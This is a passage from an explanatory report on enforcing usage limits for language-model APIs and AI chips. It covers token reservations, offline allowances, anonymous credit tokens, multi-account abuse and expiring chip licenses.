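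The drawback is that the gateway may refuse requests that would have fitted. If each of the ten had needed only 3,000 tokens, the customer could have sent them all. Providers differ in how they deal with this:

| Provider | Before the answer | During the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Deducts the input and the maximum output | Adjusts the deduction from time to time | Calculates the final count and returns unused tokens |
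| Databricks | Reserves the maximum output, or refuses the request | Keeps the reservation | Credits back unused tokens |
| Anthropic | Estimates the input | Corrects the input estimate and counts output as the model produces it | Has no output reservation to return |

In an example from Databricks' *Foundation Model APIs limits and quotas*, the system reserves 500 output tokens, the model uses 350, and the customer gets 150 back. Anthropic's method is better for customers that set a high maximum, but a gateway that uses it can enforce a strict total only by cutting off answers in progress.

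A reservation also has to use the same units as the final count. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* describes a mismatch in Bedrock, a service that sells access to several companies' models. For some models, each output token uses up five or more tokens of quota, but the initial deduction leaves out this multiplier. In one example, the system deducts 5,250 tokens at the start and 9,000 at the end. AWS calls the initial deduction "only slightly higher" than the final one, which is clearly a mistake. The reservation would have to be 10,250 tokens to cover the most the request could use. The gap does little harm in Bedrock because the quota exists to manage traffic and customers pay only for the tokens they actually use, but it would be a loophole in a quota that enforces a contract.

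Telephone companies solved much of this problem years ago for prepaid customers. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, 2019) describes a standard in which the network checks a customer's credit, reserves some of it, deducts what the customer uses and refunds the rest. The network can also request more credit during a call. An API could do the same by reserving 2,000 tokens at a time. All ten requests in the example could then start and the total would never pass 1,000,000, but some answers might stop partway through.

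### Retries, broken connections and shared counters

If a reply gets lost, the client usually sends the request again. The gateway can avoid charging twice by giving each request an identifier and returning the saved answer when that identifier is repeated. It should also store a hash of the request, because a dishonest client could attach an old identifier to a new request. Bertz recommends that only one part of the system check for duplicates, so that two parts don't each correct the same charge.

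When a connection breaks during an answer, the gateway should charge for the tokens the model generated, not the ones the client says it received. Otherwise a client could disconnect just before the end of every answer and claim it got nothing. The gateway's reservations also need an expiry time, so that a crash doesn't block the customer's quota indefinitely. Before releasing an expired reservation, the provider should check the model server's log to see how much the model generated.

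Large services have many gateways. If two gateways read the counter at the same moment, when 50,000 tokens are left, each will admit two 20,000-token requests, reserving 80,000 tokens in total. To prevent this, the system has to check the balance and make the reservation in a single step, so that no other gateway can act in between. Alternatively, it can divide the remaining tokens among the gateways, but with five gateways each would have 10,000, too few to admit even one of these requests.

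A customer's real limit is also higher when usage is counted separately in different places. According to AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock*, the service has two entry points with separate quotas, even for the same model. Anthropic applies its limits to a customer's whole organization, however many workspaces it has, but some models have their own limits. Anyone who relies on a quota to enforce an entitlement has to add up all the counters.

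### Clients that work offline

Some customers run a model on their own devices, perhaps on a ship or in a factory without a reliable connection. The model's owner can't count the tokens as the model generates them, but it can control the release of permission to generate more:

1. The owner sends the device a signed allowance that names the device, a number of tokens, an expiry date and a serial number.
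2. The device checks the signature and accepts each serial number only once.
3. It subtracts every token it generates, and stops when the balance reaches zero or the allowance expires.
4. When it next connects, it sends a signed reading of its counter and receives a new allowance.

Suppose a company has 200 devices with 50,000 tokens each. Even if every device reports that it generated nothing, the company can have hidden at most:

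200 × 50,000 = 10 million tokens

before it needs a renewal. At $4 per million tokens, that is $40. An allowance of 5,000 tokens would reduce the exposure to 1 million, but the devices would have to connect ten times as often.

The limit holds only if the device protects its counter. If the counter is an ordinary file, the company can save a copy, use all 50,000 tokens and then restore the copy to reset the count. A protected counter sits in hardware that lets the number of tokens used go up but never down. Some chips already protect their firmware in a similar way. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, under which a device runs firmware only if its version number is higher than a value in secure memory. The device also needs a clock that its user can't set back, or the user could keep the allowance from expiring.

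None of this helps if the user can copy the model's weights and run them in other software. To prevent that, the owner has to encrypt the weights so that only the attested program that counts usage can decrypt them. A company with physical access to the device may still be able to bypass this protection.

Prepaid credit removes most of the reason to hide usage, since the company pays for the 10 million tokens before its devices can generate them. The incentive returns if the owner refunds unused credit, because the company could get its money back by reporting that its devices had generated nothing. The owner should therefore base refunds on the protected counter.

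Offline allowances are much less practical for a data center. The 2,000 chips that serve a licensed model in the running example can generate up to 4 million tokens per second, so an allowance of 10 million would last two and a half seconds. A day's allowance would need to be about 346 billion tokens, worth $1.4 million at the same price. Hourly renewals would reduce the amount at risk to about $58,000, which an owner might accept, but the data center would need an almost permanent connection.

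### Limiting use without identifying the user

When a quota belongs to an account, the provider can link all of a customer's requests, and people ask language models about their health, finances and legal problems. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin propose anonymous prepaid credits as an alternative to the two existing ways of charging for requests. They object that logging in links every request to a real identity, and that a separate blockchain payment for each request is slow and expensive.

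Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, describe how such credits could work:

1. The customer's software picks a secret random number and sends it to the provider in disguised form. The provider signs it together with an amount, say 1,000 credits, without seeing the number.
2. To spend 200 credits, the software reveals the number and proves that it has a valid signature for at least 200 credits. The proof shows neither the signature nor the balance.
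3. The provider checks that nobody has used the number before and records it.
4. The provider then signs a new token for the remaining 800 credits with a new secret number, again without seeing the number or the balance.

If the customer tries to spend the same token twice, the provider recognizes its number and refuses it. But the provider can't tell which purchase a token came from or whether two requests came from the same customer.

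Schlesinger points out in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that a token can serve only one request at a time, because the customer has to wait for the change before spending again. To send ten requests at once, a customer has to divide its credits among ten tokens. If a customer misbehaves during a request, the provider can cut it off by withholding the change.

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a simpler approach, using a credential that works a fixed number of times and whose uses nobody can link. An internet standards group was developing it but stopped on July 22, 2026. The group couldn't find an attractive version whose anonymity would survive quantum computers, according to the history of the companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and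 Wood, 2026).

Anonymous credit tokens are meant to stay anonymous no matter how much computing power an attacker has, but quantum computers may be able to forge them. In *Late binding with PQ privacy*, Patton (2026) expects that a quantum computer could forge today's anonymous web tokens but couldn't link them to their owners. The signatures on credit tokens have a similar weakness. Patton thinks suitable quantum computers could arrive as early as 2029. For a quota, forgery is a worse problem than lost anonymity because forged credits would let clients exceed the limit.

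Simple anonymous limits already exist. *PACT* (Jackson, 2026) mentions that since 2022 Apple has given its users small, renewable batches of one-time tokens that websites accept without linking a person's visits. Anonymous credits for language models are still a proposal. Schlesinger reported that Cloudflare and Google were exploring credit tokens to limit AI agents, but the February 2026 draft was still a work in progress.

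The content and timing of a request can still reveal who sent it. In a comment on *ZK API Usage Credits*, omarespejel, a former machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, warned that the provider also sees how many tokens each answer contains, how quickly it starts and how long it takes. The provider could use similar patterns to link requests that the cryptography keeps separate. Charging in a few fixed sizes and delaying some answers would hide part of the pattern, but customers would pay more and wait longer.

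Anonymity also rules out some other controls. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft on software agents that visit websites, acknowledges that a site can't maintain a list of banned users or audit an agent's behavior if it doesn't know who is behind each request. The site can still limit how many requests each user makes. A provider could check a customer's identity when it sells the credits, but this wouldn't stop the customer from passing them on. Schlesinger and Katz describe a secure way to do this, in which the customer spends zero credits and gives the resulting token to somebody else. Anonymous credits are therefore a good way to limit how much anyone can use a service, but a bad way to enforce rules about who may use it, such as a ban on customers from a particular country.

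### Dividing use among many accounts

Suppose a provider limits each account to 1 million tokens per month and one company opens 40 accounts. The company can then use 40 million tokens per month, even though the provider counts each account's tokens correctly.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, an average of around 670 per account, so a per-account limit low enough to stop them would also have stopped many ordinary customers. The figures are Anthropic's own, and TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three developers had responded by the time of publication. Just Security reports that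 OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

Anthropic says much of this access came through resellers. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

The remedy is to apply the limit to the owner instead of the account, which requires identifying the owner. Identity checks at registration are the obvious first step. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts exploited most often. Even a check that can be beaten helps if it makes false identities expensive. If each one cost $50, 24,000 of them would cost $1.2 million. Low limits for new accounts also help, because a fraudster has to keep each account running for some time before it is worth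 much. Anthropic places some new customers on a lower starting tier for this reason, and AWS may adjust default quotas based on payment history and fraud.

Providers can also look for accounts that seem to belong to the same customer, for example because they share a payment method or send similar requests at coordinated times. The gateway can then apply one limit to the whole group. If the provider links 30 of the 40 accounts in the example, the company's combined limit falls from 40 million tokens to 11 million (1 million for the group and 10 million for the accounts the provider missed).

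These links will sometimes be wrong, since students at one university may share an internet address and employees of a company may share a card. Suppose 24,000 of a provider's million accounts are fraudulent. A detector that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 9,760 honest ones, so nearly one flag in three would be a mistake. It seems better to respond to a flag by temporarily lowering the account's limit and requesting identification than by banning the account.

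No provider sees all of a customer's accounts. The networks that Anthropic describes used both Anthropic's API and cloud companies that resell Claude. Anthropic now shares technical signs of such activity with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

### Capping the chips that a corporate group can use

Cloud providers can apply the same method to chips. Katten, a law firm, advises operators to track the computing power allocated to each group of related customers, across all linked sites, against the US threshold of 12 million TPP for restricted companies. Its advice doesn't show how many operators do this.

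A cap in the scheduler would work like a token reservation. Suppose the data center in the running example is linked to a second site, and a Chinese company and its subsidiaries already rent 700 H100s across the two, or 11.1 million TPP. Each site then receives a request from one of the subsidiaries for another 50 chips. Either request alone would bring the total to 11.9 million. If the sites check separately and both approve, the total is 12.7 million, which is over the threshold. The sites therefore need a shared counter that reserves the chips before either site allocates any.

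The counter has to include the maximum number of chips a contract allows, because the threshold concerns capacity. If a subsidiary normally rents 200 chips but its contract lets it expand to 1,000 automatically, a careful operator would count 1,000. Unlike a token allowance, a chip allowance is fully restored when the customer returns the chips.

A customer can't hide chips from the company that assigns them, but it can hide who owns it, so its chips will be counted toward the wrong group. It can also resell access. Katten recommends contracts that ban restricted use and resale, and that let the operator audit the customer, suspend service or end the contract. Without these terms, an operator that discovers that a customer has a hidden Chinese parent company might have to choose between breaking its contract and breaking the export rule.

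As worded, the cap also applies separately to each data center or group of linked sites. If a restricted company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it would have 7,000 chips totaling 111 million TPP, and no operator would be above 12 million. Cloud providers would have to pool their records to notice. They could limit what they share by sending a neutral body, or BIS, only each customer's ultimate parent and TPP. But even if officials discovered the ten rentals, they might find that none of them needed a license under this provision.

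Heim and colleagues also propose that cloud providers refuse computing power to developers that lack a required license. The audits of cloud use that Avellar and Grunewald propose could supply some of the evidence.

### Chip licenses that expire

A cap in the scheduler is useless against an operator that owns both the chips and the scheduler. For that case, Petrie and Aarne suggest firmware that would let a chip keep working only if it received occasional authorization from its manufacturer or a regulator. Renewing this offline allowance could depend on auditors having received evidence that the operator had followed the rules.

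The length of the license determines how much an operator can do after it starts breaking them. Suppose the operator in the running example renews the licenses for all 12,000 H100s and begins a forbidden training run the same day. If the regulator refuses the next renewal, the chips can still do this much work at 40 percent utilization:

| License period | Chip-hours before the chips stop | Possible training compute |
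|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 25.9 million | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30 days | 8.6 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 7 days | 2.0 million | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 day | 0.3 million | 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP |

The license would have to last less than about 24 days to keep a run like this below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A license could instead permit a fixed number of operations, but the chip would then need a trustworthy way to count them.

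Expiring licenses are still a proposal, and the version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved wouldn't require them. Petrie and Aarne think existing chips might need only a firmware update, which would be much faster than replacing the hardware. The chip designer would have to help with the update, because chips with secure boot (a check of the manufacturer's signature at startup) accept only signed firmware. An attacker with physical access may be able to defeat that check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment. Opening thousands of servers to do this would be slow and hard to hide from inspectors, so expiring licenses would still make large-scale cheating more difficult.

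### Outages, shut-off powers, privacy and lock-in

If the server that grants permission fails, a strict system stops serving honest customers too. Bertz's standard lets the operator decide in advance what happens when the network can't reach the credit server. If service continues without a limit, a client may try to cause the failure to avoid its quota. It is better to give each gateway a small emergency reserve. If five gateways held 10,000 tokens each, the customer could keep working, and no more than 50,000 tokens would depend on local counters. Similarly, a chip with a 30-day license that requests renewal after 15 days could keep running through a two-week outage, although a longer license also gives a cheating operator more time.

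The power to refuse license renewal could also be abused. A government might use it to stop chips abroad during a trade dispute, and a hacker who stole the signing key could interfere with data centers that hospitals and banks depend on. Requiring several organizations to approve a refusal would make abuse harder. Petrie and Aarne also want outsiders to be able to check the hardware for secret controls. But foreign buyers would still depend on whoever grants the licenses, and these safeguards may not persuade a country that distrusts the United States.

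Privacy seems easier to protect. A license server has to identify the chip requesting a license and confirm that it passed its checks, but this doesn't require the operator's code or data. The pooled cloud records are more sensitive because they show how much computing power each company buys. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that customers may move to countries with less oversight. They argue that many countries would have to adopt the same rules, which is hard to achieve when some of them profit from hosting the data centers.

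Customers can also become dependent on the company that enforces the limit. Jackson, writing for the browser maker Mozilla, objects that Apple's tokens require a device on which Apple decides what software is acceptable. Prepaid anonymous credits would avoid this problem because they require a purchase rather than a particular device. With expiring licenses, dependence on the manufacturer would be harder to avoid, since working chips could become useless if it went out of business or stopped supporting an old model. A law could require the manufacturer to deposit its signing keys with a trustee, or to issue a permanent license when support ends, though chips with permanent licenses would no longer be subject to the quota.
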